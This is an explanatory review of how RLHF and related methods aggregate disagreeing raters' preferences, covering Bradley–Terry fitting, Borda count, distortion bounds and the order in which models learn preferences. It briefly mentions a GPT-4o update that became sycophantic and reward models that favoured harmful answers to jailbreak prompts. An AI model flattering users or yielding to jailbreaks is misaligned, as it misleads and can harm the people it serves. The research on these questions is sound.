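# Do Intense or Certain Raters Dominate What Feedback-Trained Models Learn?

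## How feedback trains a model, and what it means for some raters to dominate

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns a language model, which on its own only continues text, into a chatbot whose answers people like. Developers collect people's judgements of the model's answers, then train the model to produce more of what those people favoured. Social media feeds learn in much the same way from clicks and replies. A rater is anyone whose feedback trains a model, from a paid contractor to a user who taps a heart under an answer. Raters disagree, but the finished model must still give an answer. The question is whether people with strong or steady views pull its answers towards their views more than their numbers warrant.

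### From choices to a chatbot

InstructGPT, which OpenAI built shortly before ChatGPT, is a simple example of the method. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, forty contractors, whom OpenAI chose partly through a screening test, wrote good answers to prompts, and the developers trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked the model's answers to prompts from a set of about 33,000, and the developers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. In the last step, the language model answered prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model rather than a person scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

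Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this aligns the model to "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers. They also found that contractors who had labelled none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as those who had. This is reassuring about answers most people would agree are better, but much less so about prompts on which people disagree, which the team left for later work.

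A reward model outputs one number per answer, while raters mostly supply choices between two answers. The bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of a rater choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the gap *d* between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ), where *d* = score of A − score of B

A score gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the percentage.

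Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice it minimises the log loss, which is −ln P(the answer the rater chose) for each label. At a gap of 1 in A's favour, a label for A adds 0.31 to the loss and a label for B adds 1.31. Suppose raters supply 100 labels on one pair and 73 of them favour A. The average loss is 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.58 at a gap of 1 and 0.86 at a gap of 3. The fitted gap is close to 1, which reproduces the 73%. If all 100 labels favour A, no finite gap is best, because widening it always lowers the loss a little more. Something outside the formula has to stop the widening, such as the common practice of passing over the data only once. In *Lecture 2* of an online course on RLHF, Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

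*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train a chatbot without a separate reward model. Its method, DPO, scores an answer by how much more probable it is under the chatbot being trained than under the starting model, on a logarithmic scale. The same log loss then trains the chatbot directly, in a single stage.

A small gap in score between two answers can make a large difference to how often the trained model gives each one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys RLHF using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into collective decisions. In the idealised case it analyses, the final stage of training multiplies the odds of answer A against answer B by e^(score gap × tilt strength), where the developer sets the tilt strength. If 55% of the labels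 favour A, the score gap is about 0.2. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often, then at a tilt strength of 15 the trained model gives A about twenty times as often as B. It therefore matters who supplied the labels that gave A its lead.

The log loss does not include that information. Developers normally use pooled training, which fits one reward model to everyone's labels without recording who gave which. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe the result as the utility function of a "mythical" user. This user's tastes best explain all the choices together, but they need not match those of any actual rater, or even the raters' average.

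### Four routes to dominance

Some raters could shape this mythical user more than others through their intensity, their consistency, the volume of their labels, or self-selection.

Intensity is how much a rater cares which of two answers the model gives. When friends share a dish, the one with a nut allergy cares far more than the others about what they order. Consistency is how reliably a rater makes the same choice when shown the same comparison again. Volume is the number of labels a rater contributes. Self-selection means that people decide for themselves whether to give feedback, which is why hotel comment cards come mostly from guests who had a wonderful or dreadful stay.

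Intensity, consistency, volume and self-selection affect training at different points. Intensity has no direct effect, because an ordinary label records which answer the rater preferred but not how strongly. Even when developers ask about strength, they often discard the answer. Lambert's *Preference Data* recounts that raters for an early version of Anthropic's Claude marked their preferences on an eight-point scale, and the developers then reduced each mark to a win or loss. Consistency does affect training, because a consistent rater's labels mostly favor the same answer. Over a hundred repetitions of one comparison, a rater who is certain nearly always makes the same choice and might produce 98 labels for A and 2 for B, while a mild rater, whose choice is close to a coin toss, might produce 52 and 48. Volume matters because the loss has one term per label, so people who submit more labels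 contribute more terms. Self-selection acts before training begins, because people who never respond contribute no terms.

Developers do limit some kinds of concentration. Ouyang and colleagues took at most 200 prompts from any one customer account. In *CharacterFlywheel*, which describes the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) kept any single character to 3% of the conversations they selected. Both caps affect which conversations are judged, but neither limits how many judgements one rater may supply.

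Intensity and consistency are different things, although people who care a lot often know what they want. Someone who always buys the same toothpaste may be just as content with any other brand. A parent choosing between two schools may lean one way on Monday and the other on Tuesday, even though nothing that year matters more to the family. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert lists ordinary reasons for wavering that have little to do with indifference: preferences drift during and after labelling, and they depend on how someone frames the comparison.

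Theoretical models, however, often link how much a rater has at stake to how consistently they choose. Gölz and colleagues give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, which measures how much the answer is worth to that user. Each user then chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with *d* equal to the difference in utility times a constant β that is the same for everybody. Users with more at stake are therefore always more consistent. If β varies from person to person, they need not be. A rater with a utility difference of 0.2 picks the better answer 73% of the time if β is 5, and 98% of the time if β is 20. A rater with a difference of 0.8 and a β of 5 also picks it 98% of the time. The two 98% raters produce the same pattern of labels, although one has four times as much at stake.

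Volume and self-selection can also occur separately. A contractor may work through a thousand assigned comparisons without volunteering an opinion on any of them, and a user who does volunteer feedback may tap a heart only once a year.

### Overrepresented by what standard?

A group is overrepresented if it has more influence than it should, but people disagree about how much influence a group should have. Two standards are useful here. The equal-vote yardstick gives each person the same weight, however strongly they feel. The average-utility yardstick weights people by how much they have at stake, so the best answer is the one with the highest average utility across everyone.

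There is no fact about who dominated a decision without a standard for how much influence each person should have. Suppose ten people share an office with one window. Seven slightly prefer it open, by 0.1 units of utility each, and three have hay fever and prefer it shut, by 0.6 each. The window would be opened under an equal vote, seven to three. Maximizing average utility would keep it shut, because opening it would cost the three 1.8 in total and gain the seven only 0.7. If the window stays shut, the three had far more than their share of influence by the equal-vote standard, but exactly the right amount by the average-utility standard. By that second standard, the seven would have had too much influence if the window had been open.

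Equal voting lets a bare majority with almost nothing at stake seriously harm everyone else. Average utility requires a common scale for different people's feelings, and it gives more influence to anyone who exaggerates. Another standard, Nash welfare, multiplies people's utilities instead of adding them. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The answers tie on both votes and average utility, but the first has higher Nash welfare (for two people, 2 × 2 against 3 × 1).

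Ordinary comparisons show how many raters prefer each option, but not how much is at stake for each rater. If each of the ten office workers picks their preferred option once, the data are seven labels for open and three for shut, and they would be the same if the seven were the ones with strong feelings. Gölz and colleagues derive a bound from this limitation. When each user supplies a single comparison, then for any training method there is some population in which the best available answer yields about 2.5 times the average utility of what the method delivers, at a β of 5.

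Collecting more data from each rater can help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain structural assumptions, two comparisons per rater are enough to recover which types of rater a population contains, and that the time a rater takes to decide also gives some information about intensity. Standard RLHF is not designed to use this extra information, and the bound from Gölz and colleagues applies to standard RLHF no matter how many comparisons each user provides.

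### Paid, volunteered and recorded feedback

Which of the four routes is open depends heavily on where the feedback comes from.

In paid annotation, a company hires people, gives them detailed instructions and decides what they will judge. Annotators therefore have little room to choose which comparisons they judge, and the intensity of their feelings matters less because they are supposed to follow the guidelines. Some can still have more influence by judging more comparisons. Paid work remains central. Lambert writes in 2026 that professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular language models, and that a smallish contract costs about $500,000. Anthropic says in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that it still engages crowd workers for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

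Volunteered feedback consists of the thumbs, hearts and comments that users choose to leave. It comes from the people the product is for, and *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason for training Meta's assistant partly on heart reactions, alongside reward models for helpfulness and safety that learn from expert annotators. But because users decide whether to respond, those with intense feelings can be overrepresented if they are the most likely to do so. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on a weighted set of reward signals, which in one short-lived GPT-4o update included thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Anthropic (2026) lists user data from feedback and bug reports among the training material for Claude Haiku 5.5, but does not say how much the feedback influences the model.

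Engagement is recorded behaviour, such as clicks, replies, reactions and return visits, that a company uses as a training signal. Users who never volunteer an opinion still have some influence, but heavy users produce much more data than light ones. Engagement overlaps with volunteered feedback, since a heart reaction is both a deliberate rating and a logged event.

Meta's AI characters are trained on all three kinds of feedback. Nie and colleagues say they aim for engagement, but their main reward comes from trained annotators who pick the more engaging of two responses, because the team found user signals noisy even after heavy filtering. They kept two of the user signals they tried, the predicted chances that a user will give a thumbs-up and will write again within ten minutes, and used them to select examples for further training. PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement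 metrics with new user survey model* (2026) reports that Meta now also shows Facebook users randomised surveys asking how well a video matches their interests, after finding that watch time and likes didn't capture what people wanted to see. Random surveys reduce self-selection in who is asked, but people can still ignore them.

AI models can also take the rater's place and pick the better of two answers. Lambert notes that many new projects use no human preference data because of its cost and difficulty, and that the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown outside the companies. An AI rater needs some standard to judge by. In Constitutional AI, a model judges answers against written principles. Halpern and colleagues point out that these principles also come from combining people's preferences, so the disagreement shifts to the people who have a say in the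 principles.

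## A certain minority against a mild majority: the calculation

The simplest case has one prompt, two answers and two groups of raters. Thirty per cent of the raters are nearly certain and choose answer A over answer B 95% of the time. The other 70% mildly prefer B and choose A 40% of the time. Every rater responds and supplies the same number of labels, so volume and self-selection do not affect the result.

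The share of all labels that favour A is

0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.285 + 0.280 = 0.565

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a score gap of ln(0.565 / 0.435) = 0.26 reproduces that 56.5%. Pooled training therefore scores A, the certain raters' choice, above B. Seven raters in ten lean to B, so B should have won by the equal-vote yardstick.

Judging by average utility gives a different result. Suppose for now that everyone has the same β, as in the model of Gölz and colleagues, so that how often a rater chooses A indicates how much that rater has at stake. Inverting the Bradley–Terry formula gives each certain rater a utility gap of ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94 in A's favour, and each mild rater a gap of ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41 in B's favour. The average over everyone is 0.30 × 2.94 − 0.70 × 0.41, or about 0.60 in A's favour, so A is the better answer on average. The fitted gap of 0.26 is less than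 half of that, so pooled training gave the certain raters less weight than their stakes would justify, even though their preferred answer won.

Comparing one rater from each group shows how both can be true. A rater's pull on the pooled rate is the distance between their probability of choosing A and 0.5. This is 0.45 for a certain rater and 0.10 for a mild one. Each certain rater has 4.5 times the pull of a mild one, but a utility gap 7.3 times as large.

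Whether A is the better answer depends on how much the raters have at stake, which their choice rates may not reveal. If the certain raters choose consistently out of habit and have no more at stake than anyone else, B has the higher average utility and the minority has imposed the worse answer. With these numbers, A is better on average only if a certain rater has more than 2.3 times as much at stake as a mild one, because the mild raters outnumber the certain ones by 70 to 30. Pooled training underweights the certain raters only if they have more than 4.5 times as much at stake. Between 2.3 and 4.5 times, A is better on average, but training gives the certain raters too much weight.

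The labels alone cannot distinguish these cases, but response times might help. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) models a choice as a process that drifts towards one answer, faster when the rater's preference is more intense. If that model holds and preferences are linear in the features of the answers, labels and response times together are enough to recover the population's average preference, even when raters are anonymous. But a quick answer can also come from habit, so response times don't fully separate people who care from people who are used to one option.

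### How far certainty can carry a minority

Nobody can choose A more than 100% of the time, so no rater's pull can exceed 0.5. A rater who picks A 95% of the time already has a pull of 0.45, so caring ten times as much could add at most 0.05.

This sets a minimum size for a winning minority. If the majority chooses A 40% of the time, raters who always choose A must make up more than one-sixth of the total to win. A tenth of the raters would lose however strongly they felt. The majority could choose B much more often than 60% of the time, and small changes in that rate can reverse the result.

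| Minority | Majority | Labels for A | Fitted gap | Average utility gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, choosing A 95% of the time | 70%, choosing A 40% of the time | 56.5% | 0.26 for A | 0.60 for A |
| 30%, choosing A 95% of the time | 70%, always choosing B, with the same stakes as above | 28.5% | 0.92 for B | 0.60 for A |
| 10%, choosing A 99% of the time | 90%, choosing A 44% of the time | 49.5% | 0.02 for B | 0.24 for A |

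In the middle row, the mild raters always report their leaning. Nobody has changed sides or cares more than before, but B now wins easily. The majority lost in the original case because its raters answered inconsistently. A developer could produce the middle row by showing each rater the same comparison many times and keeping only that rater's more frequent choice.

Taking a majority vote across raters would not have the same effect. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers keep only the majority's choice for each comparison before fitting the reward model. In the original case, A has 56.5% of the labels, so with enough raters per comparison A would win the vote, and the data would show no disagreement.

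In the bottom row, the minority is more certain than before but much smaller, with nine mild raters for every certain one. A certain rater has about eight times the pull of a mild one, so B wins narrowly. But a certain rater also has 19 times as much at stake, so A has the higher average utility. In general, the minority's option wins the labels when its raters' advantage in pull exceeds the ratio by which they are outnumbered, and it has the higher average utility when their advantage in stakes exceeds that ratio. Because pull has a ceiling and stakes do not, there will always be minorities that lose the labels even though their option has the higher average utility.

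*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives a starker example. Seventy per cent of users prefer one option by a utility gap of 1, so they choose it 73% of the time. The other 30% prefer the alternative by a gap that can be arbitrarily large. The majority's option wins however large that gap is, because each group's pull is its share of users multiplied by how far its choice rate exceeds 50%. The majority contributes 0.70 × 0.23 = 0.16, and the minority can never contribute more than 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.15. The loss to the minority, and so to the population as a whole, has no upper limit.

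Aouad and colleagues also derive a general formula for the weights, using a model in which a user's utility from an answer is the sum of the answer's features, each multiplied by the user's taste for that feature. If the differences in features between the compared answers follow a normal distribution, pooled training learns a weighted average of everyone's tastes. Each user's weight is the average variance of their choices, and a choice made with probability *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). This variance is 0.25 when the user is equally likely to pick either answer and 0.0475 when the user has a 95% chance of picking one of them. They conclude that standard training "amplifies the influence of uncertain users while diminishing that of confident ones".

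That is consistent with the 4.5-to-1 advantage above, although it sounds like the opposite. The weight in their formula multiplies the user's utility, so it measures influence per unit of stake. A confident user has less influence per unit but more in total. Their claim that users with almost no variance "are ignored" in the limit is too strong. As a user's tastes grow stronger, the weight shrinks roughly in proportion, so the weight multiplied by the strength of the tastes approaches a ceiling rather than zero.

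Their proposed remedy, the sign estimator, replaces the log loss with one that counts only how often the reward model orders a pair differently from the label. If people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, the sign estimator ranks answers by average utility. Standard training does not always do this, even with that symmetry. In a simulation with AI personas modelled on real users, the reward model contradicted the population's average preference on 8% of comparisons with the sign estimator, down from 12%. The sign estimator would not help in the bottom row of the table, where the population is far from symmetric. With only two answers, it picks whichever has more than half of the labels.

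### More than two answers: the Borda count

Real prompts have many possible answers. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They prove that pooled training ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. Here, an answer's Borda count is the average probability that a random rater prefers it to another answer drawn at random. With only two answers, the one with more of the labels ranks first.

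Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. When the log loss is at its minimum, the win rate that the model predicts for each answer, averaged over its opponents, must equal the answer's actual average win rate. Otherwise, changing that answer's score could lower the loss further. The predicted rate always rises with the score, so an answer with a higher actual win rate must have a higher score.

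The theorem assumes unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable score for every answer. A real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters, so the rule can fail. Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which every rater prefers one answer to another and the fitted model still ranks the other answer higher. The Borda result is best read as describing the target of pooled training.

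Borda count compresses extreme utilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues treat each recorded choice as a definite preference and count any wavering as part of the hidden context. An answer's Borda count is then its percentile in each rater's private ranking, averaged over raters. Because a percentile can't exceed 100, a rater whose favourite answer would change their life adds no more to its count than a rater who finds it barely better than the runner-up. If a rater's utilities follow a bell curve, the percentile rises steeply with utility among middling answers and levels off among very good and very bad ones, whereas average utility does not level off.

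Their example is a hypothetical chatbot that helps American high school students apply to college. A company trains it on feedback from its customers, about 80% of whom have high incomes. Most users prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The majority gains a little, and the low-income students may not learn how they could afford college. As with the office window, the option with the higher average utility loses the vote.

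This is the middle row of the table again, where the majority has little at stake but reports its preference every time. If the high-income students were so indifferent that they chose the other content only 55% of the time, and the low-income students always chose the grant, then 56% of the labels would favour the grant and the chatbot would mention it. The pessimistic version seems more realistic. People can easily reject information that plainly doesn't apply to them, however small the nuisance, so this majority would probably be quite consistent.

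The calculation does not show that training should simply give more weight to intense preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues think average utility would serve the low-income students better, but they warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be "quite dangerous". The calculation does not distinguish a student who needs financial aid from a zealot who wants the chatbot to preach. Siththaranjan and colleagues also note that Borda count can give raters a reason to misreport their preferences.

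Borda count and average utility often agree. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the two rankings match if raters' departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. The rankings can differ when some answers are far more divisive than others, as the Pell Grant is. The researchers also prove that in some populations, pooled training ranks some pair in the wrong order even though, for every pair of answers, most of the feedback favours the one with higher average utility. No algorithm can get every case right from comparisons alone.

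### An intense minority that the labels hide

Gölz and colleagues quantify this limit with the worst-case factor of about 2.5 at a β of 5. The population that produces this factor is an extreme version of the one in the two-group calculation.

The example uses a long list of answers, one of which is special. A minority of 2.5% values the special answer at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 97.5% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. At a β of 5, the minority chooses the special answer over an ordinary one 99.3% of the time. The majority is almost indifferent and chooses it 48.8% of the time. The proof sets the sizes of the groups so that these rates average out to exactly 50%. Everyone is indifferent between any two ordinary answers, so those comparisons also split evenly.

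Each comparison in the data is then equally likely to go either way. The data don't distinguish the special answer from the others, so any rule that uses one comparison per user can only guess, and with a long enough list it will almost always guess wrong. The special answer has an average utility of about 0.025 and each of the others about 0.010, which gives the factor of 2.5.

Dividing relative stakes by relative pull gives the same factor. Each member of the minority has 100 times as much at stake as a member of the majority but only about 39 times the pull, so the factor is 100/39, or roughly 2.5. In the 30% against 70% case, it is 7.3/4.5, or 1.6. The factor grows with β because more consistent raters are more often on the flat part of the curve, where extra intensity barely changes their choices.

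The factor of 2.5 falls to 2.34 with the β of about 4.6 that Gölz and colleagues suggest, which assumes that a rater would pick the worst possible answer over the best one 1% of the time. They consider 2.34 quite reasonable for a worst case. The absolute loss in this population is also tiny, about 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. If every user's vote counts equally, there is no loss, since 97.5% of users slightly prefer what they get.

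### A tiny minority that decides the answer

Another construction by Gölz and colleagues reverses the outcome. Here a small, intense group gets its way, and both yardsticks say it shouldn't.

There are three kinds of answer, called popular, fallback and niche. The majority values the popular answer at 1, the fallback at 0.2 and the niche answer at 0. The minority values the niche answer at 1 and the other two at 0. With a β of 5, the minority is 6.3% of the population. The popular answer comes in about 600 interchangeable versions, so the fallback and niche answers are nearly always compared with one of those versions.

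Against the popular answer, the fallback wins 4.8% of its comparisons and the niche answer wins 6.9%, so pooled training gives the niche answer a higher score than the fallback. If raters compared the two directly, 69% of the labels would favour the fallback, but such comparisons are too rare to change that ranking.

The majority favors the popular answer so strongly that comparisons with it barely reveal the majority's preference for the fallback over the niche answer. Its members choose the fallback over the popular answer 1.8% of the time and the niche answer over the popular one 0.7% of the time, a difference of about one percentage point. Members of the minority choose the niche answer over the popular one 99.3% of the time but the fallback over the popular one only half the time, a difference of 49 points. Even with fifteen times as many members, the majority can't offset the minority's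 larger difference.

None of this would matter if the chatbot could give the popular answer, which has both the highest score and the highest average utility. But in this construction the starting model almost never gives that answer, and it gives the fallback and the niche answer about equally often. The limit on drift from the starting model is too tight to make the popular answer common but loose enough to allow any mixture of the other two. Training therefore moves almost all of the probability to the niche answer.

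The result has about a third of the average utility of the fallback (0.06 against 0.19), and 94% of people would have preferred the fallback. The damage grows exponentially with β. At a β of 10, with many more versions of the popular answer, a minority of one person in 2,200 decides the outcome, and the fallback would have had 220 times the average utility.

In the population of coin tosses, the model can give any answer, and the minority loses because its labels exactly cancel the majority's. The minority wins in this case because most of the comparisons involve an answer that the drift limit prevents the model from giving. The majority would get its favourite answer without that limit, and the scores would reflect its preference between the fallback and the niche answer if enough comparisons pitted those two directly against each other.

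In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues study RLHF with a cap on the scores and confirm that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the answers in the comparison data and the answers the starting model gives. When the two match, the loss grows only in proportion to β, the best growth rate any method can achieve. The title's description of RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner" seems fair for matched data.

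So the minority's victory shows a risk in how developers collect data more than a general rule about intense raters. A developer who reuses comparisons of another model's answers could create such a mismatch. The hundreds of interchangeable versions are also plausible, since, as Halpern and colleagues point out, language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. They add that standard reward training is sensitive to how many of these paraphrases are in the comparisons.

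Nash learning from human feedback, which uses no scores, avoids the exponential loss. It trains the chatbot so that raters prefer its answers at least half the time over those of any other model within the same drift limit. Gölz and colleagues prove that, whichever pairs the raters compare, its loss never exceeds the unavoidable factor, which is about 2.5 at a β of 5.

### Two certain groups and a lukewarm coffee

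In all these cases, the certain raters have an advantage because the other raters waver. When two groups with strong preferences disagree, that advantage disappears, and the outcome may please neither group.

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, simulate two annotators who judge coffee by its temperature. One loves iced coffee and supplies two-fifths of the labels, while the other loves hot coffee and supplies the rest. Their favourite temperatures are −2.5 and 2.5 on an arbitrary scale from −10 to 10. Each comparison offers two random temperatures, and the data record the choice but not who made it. A model that learns from the pooled labels as if they came from one person outputs lukewarm temperatures, which neither annotator enjoys.

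This happens because the annotators disagree about cups between their two favourite temperatures. When both cups fall in that range, the iced-coffee drinker takes the cooler one and the hot-coffee drinker usually takes the warmer one, so the labels split fairly evenly and the fitted scores come out close together. When one cup is scalding or frozen and the other is in between, both annotators choose the one in between. The model therefore learns to avoid the extremes and to treat everything in the middle as roughly equal, and most of the middle is lukewarm. The iced-coffee drinker's range of acceptable temperatures is only a quarter as wide as the hot-coffee drinker's, but this doesn't make the model favour iced coffee.

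A single person who liked both iced and hot coffee would not have caused this problem. Dumoulin and colleagues show this in an experiment on sentence length with language models. They trained one model on short sentences and another on long ones, then used the two as artificial annotators for 32,768 pairs of sentences. When each label came from one or the other at random, the model trained on the labels wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator would. When the labels came from a single artificial annotator that favored both short and long sentences, the trained model learned to write both. In the coffee example, they also separated the two annotators' preferences without knowing who had supplied which label, but the same approach failed with the language model.

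Borda count inherently tends towards this kind of compromise. According to Halpern and colleagues, it favours answers that are broadly acceptable over answers that some people love and others hate. That is an advantage when an acceptable compromise exists, but critics have long complained that it makes the results bland.

Something similar happens with human labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 52% of the jailbreaks. The figure was 4% for a model trained on the harmlessness labels and 25% for one trained on both.

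They then trained a reward model that gives each answer a range of plausible scores, with a wider range where the labels conflict. Judging answers by the low end of that range reduced the figure to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. This method favours caution wherever raters disagree, which helps against jailbreaks but would not help the iced-coffee drinker.

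A café would solve the problem by asking each customer what they want. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that chatbots with user accounts can do something similar because they can access a user's custom instructions, settings and stored memories. The same model can then give different answers to different people, just as a café can serve hot drinks to some customers and iced drinks to others.

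## Which preferences a model learns first

The two-group calculation assumed that training continues until the scores fit the labels as closely as possible. Real training often stops after one pass over the data. If a model learns consistent preferences sooner than inconsistent ones, stopping early might give raters who are certain an advantage beyond what they gain from pooled choice rates.

### How conflicting labels cancel

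Training starts with score gaps near zero and changes them in small updates. In *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) write the update from a single DPO label as a direction multiplied by a weight. The direction makes the chosen answer more probable and the rejected one less so. The weight is the probability the model currently gives to the opposite choice. It is 0.5 when the gap is zero, so all labels start with about the same weight. The log loss for a reward model works the same way.

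At the first update, the rater who gives 98 labels for A and 2 for B pushes A's score up by 49 units and down by 1, a net push of 48. The mild rater, who gives 52 labels for A and 48 for B, pushes it up by 26 and down by 24, a net push of 2. Both raters give 100 labels, but 96 of the mild rater's labels cancel out.

As A's score rises, each further label for A changes the scores less, and each label for B changes them more. These effects cancel out when the predicted rate of preference for A matches the share of labels that favour A. The table shows two separate comparisons, one where 95% of the labels favour A and one where 60% do. Each update takes the share of labels favouring A, subtracts the predicted rate, and adds the result to A's lead over B in score.

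| Training | Gap with 95% for A | Gap with 60% for A | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 update | 0.45 | 0.10 | 4.5 |
| 10 updates | 1.97 | 0.38 | 5.2 |
| To the end | 2.94 | 0.41 | 7.3 |

The model learns the consistent preference first in the sense that this preference has the larger gap throughout. But after ten updates, the mild preference has moved 94% of the way to its final value, compared with 67% for the consistent one. In this simple setting, stopping training early reduces the certain raters' lead.

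Stopping training early also doesn't change the winner when two groups disagree about a single comparison. If 30% of raters are certain and 70% are mild, the first update favours A, and so does every later one.

If the order of learning matters, it is because of factors this arithmetic leaves out. A real model's scores share parameters, so an update for one comparison also changes the scores for others. The model also sees a limited number of labels. If a rater chooses A 52% of the time, B will outnumber A in about three of every ten batches of 100 labels, and those batches will push the model the wrong way.

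### Behaviours that are easy to tell apart

Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, gave an early account of the order in which a real language model learns preferences. They used a set of personas from Anthropic, such as agreeableness or subscribing to Buddhism, each with 500 statements that fit it and 500 that go against it. They trained Meta's Llama-2-7B with DPO to answer yes when asked whether it would say a fitting statement, and no when asked about the others.

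A language model represents each statement as a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Im and Li's key quantity, preference distinguishability, is the distance between the average embedding of the fitting statements and that of the opposing statements. A large distance means that the model can already distinguish the two kinds of statement fairly easily.

Their first theorem shows that, with the training settings fixed, the total change in the weights of the model's last layer is at most a constant times the number of updates times the distinguishability. This upper bound alone doesn't prove that the model learns more distinguishable preferences faster. A second theorem gives a lower bound. If the statements of each kind are similar enough to one another, the model's boundary between yes and no approaches a near-optimal one at a rate at least proportional to distinguishability, for a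 limited number of updates.

Im and Li's experiments agreed with the theory. Among five behaviours, the loss fell faster for the more distinguishable ones, with Buddhism the most distinguishable and average utilitarianism the least. This held whether they trained only the last layer or the whole model, and they found a similar pattern in a second model, Mistral-7B.

The researchers then trained pairs of behaviours together. For each behaviour, the difference between the two average embeddings is a vector, and the first update follows the average of these vectors. If one vector is three times as long as the other and they are at right angles, the first update improves the behaviour with the longer vector nine times as much as the other. In the experiments, the loss fell faster for the behaviour with the higher predicted priority. When the two priorities were close, the losses fell at almost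 the same rate.

Im and Li varied the behaviours but not the raters. Every statement had one fixed label, so the labels contained no uncertainty or disagreement. Statements about Buddhism may be easier for a language model to recognise than statements about average utilitarianism, however reliably people label them.

Im and Li did not test raters who make random mistakes, but their formula suggests how a rater's consistency would affect learning. Random mistakes mix the two sets of statements, which brings their averages closer together. If a rater labels 95% of the statements correctly, the arrow keeps 90% of its length, but at 60% it keeps only 20%. That is a ratio of 4.5 to 1, the same as between the raters' pulls in the two-group calculation.

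### Clear comparisons and hard ones

Models also learn some ordinary comparisons of answers before others. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) took 300 comparisons that a model had not trained on and recorded the training step after which it reliably ranked each preferred answer higher. Models learned the comparisons in much the same order across 40 runs with four models and different samples of training data. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) compared groups of 5,000 training pairs and found that the loss fell faster when the two answers differed more in quality.

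Inconsistent labelling is only one possible reason a model learns some comparisons late. When Gao and colleagues reversed the labels on the hardest 40% of a dataset, the model did no better, which suggests that wrong labels were not the main problem. They think these comparisons depend on differences too subtle for the model.

In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) looked at the effect on the finished chatbot. They trained a reward model on public Anthropic data, measured the score gap it gave each training pair, and trained new reward models on only the pairs with the largest gaps. This selection also made the remaining gaps more uniform. When the reward model was trained on the top 60% of pairs, a chatbot based on Llama-2-7B beat the dataset's preferred answers 89.8% of the time, as judged by GPT-4, compared with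 80.1% using all the pairs. For Mistral-7B, the win rate rose from 64.3% to 75.0%. These are the best results from several cut-offs, so they probably overstate the method's benefit a little.

Their explanation is that most datasets contain one label per pair. A single label records a complete win for one side, which is nearly accurate if people would choose A 98% of the time but much less accurate if they would choose it 55% of the time. Pairs with large gaps did seem to be clearer. When GPT-4 judged 512 pairs twelve times each, it was unanimous on more than half of the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, but on fewer than 40% of the fifth with the smallest.

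The new reward models were about as accurate on test data as those trained on the full dataset, but more confident. Performance fell when Lin and colleagues kept less than about half the data. They attribute this to the reward model learning an oversimplified preference.

How clear a comparison is depends on what is being compared as well as on who is rating it. Nearly everyone is consistent about whether an answer gets a sum right, but many people waver between two decent poems. Two groups of certain raters with opposite preferences can also cancel each other out and leave a small score gap. Lin and colleagues show that clear data help training, but they don't show that models serve consistent people better.

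### Opposed preferences and formatting

When opposing labels cancel, the model may learn something that neither side cares about. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe building reward models from a pool of 40 million preference pairs. In early experiments, they found that mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to make reward models learn spurious patterns, such as the format of the text. They could avoid this by first writing out what each pair should be judged on, then leaving out conflicting preferences. They give no figures and call the finding under-studied.

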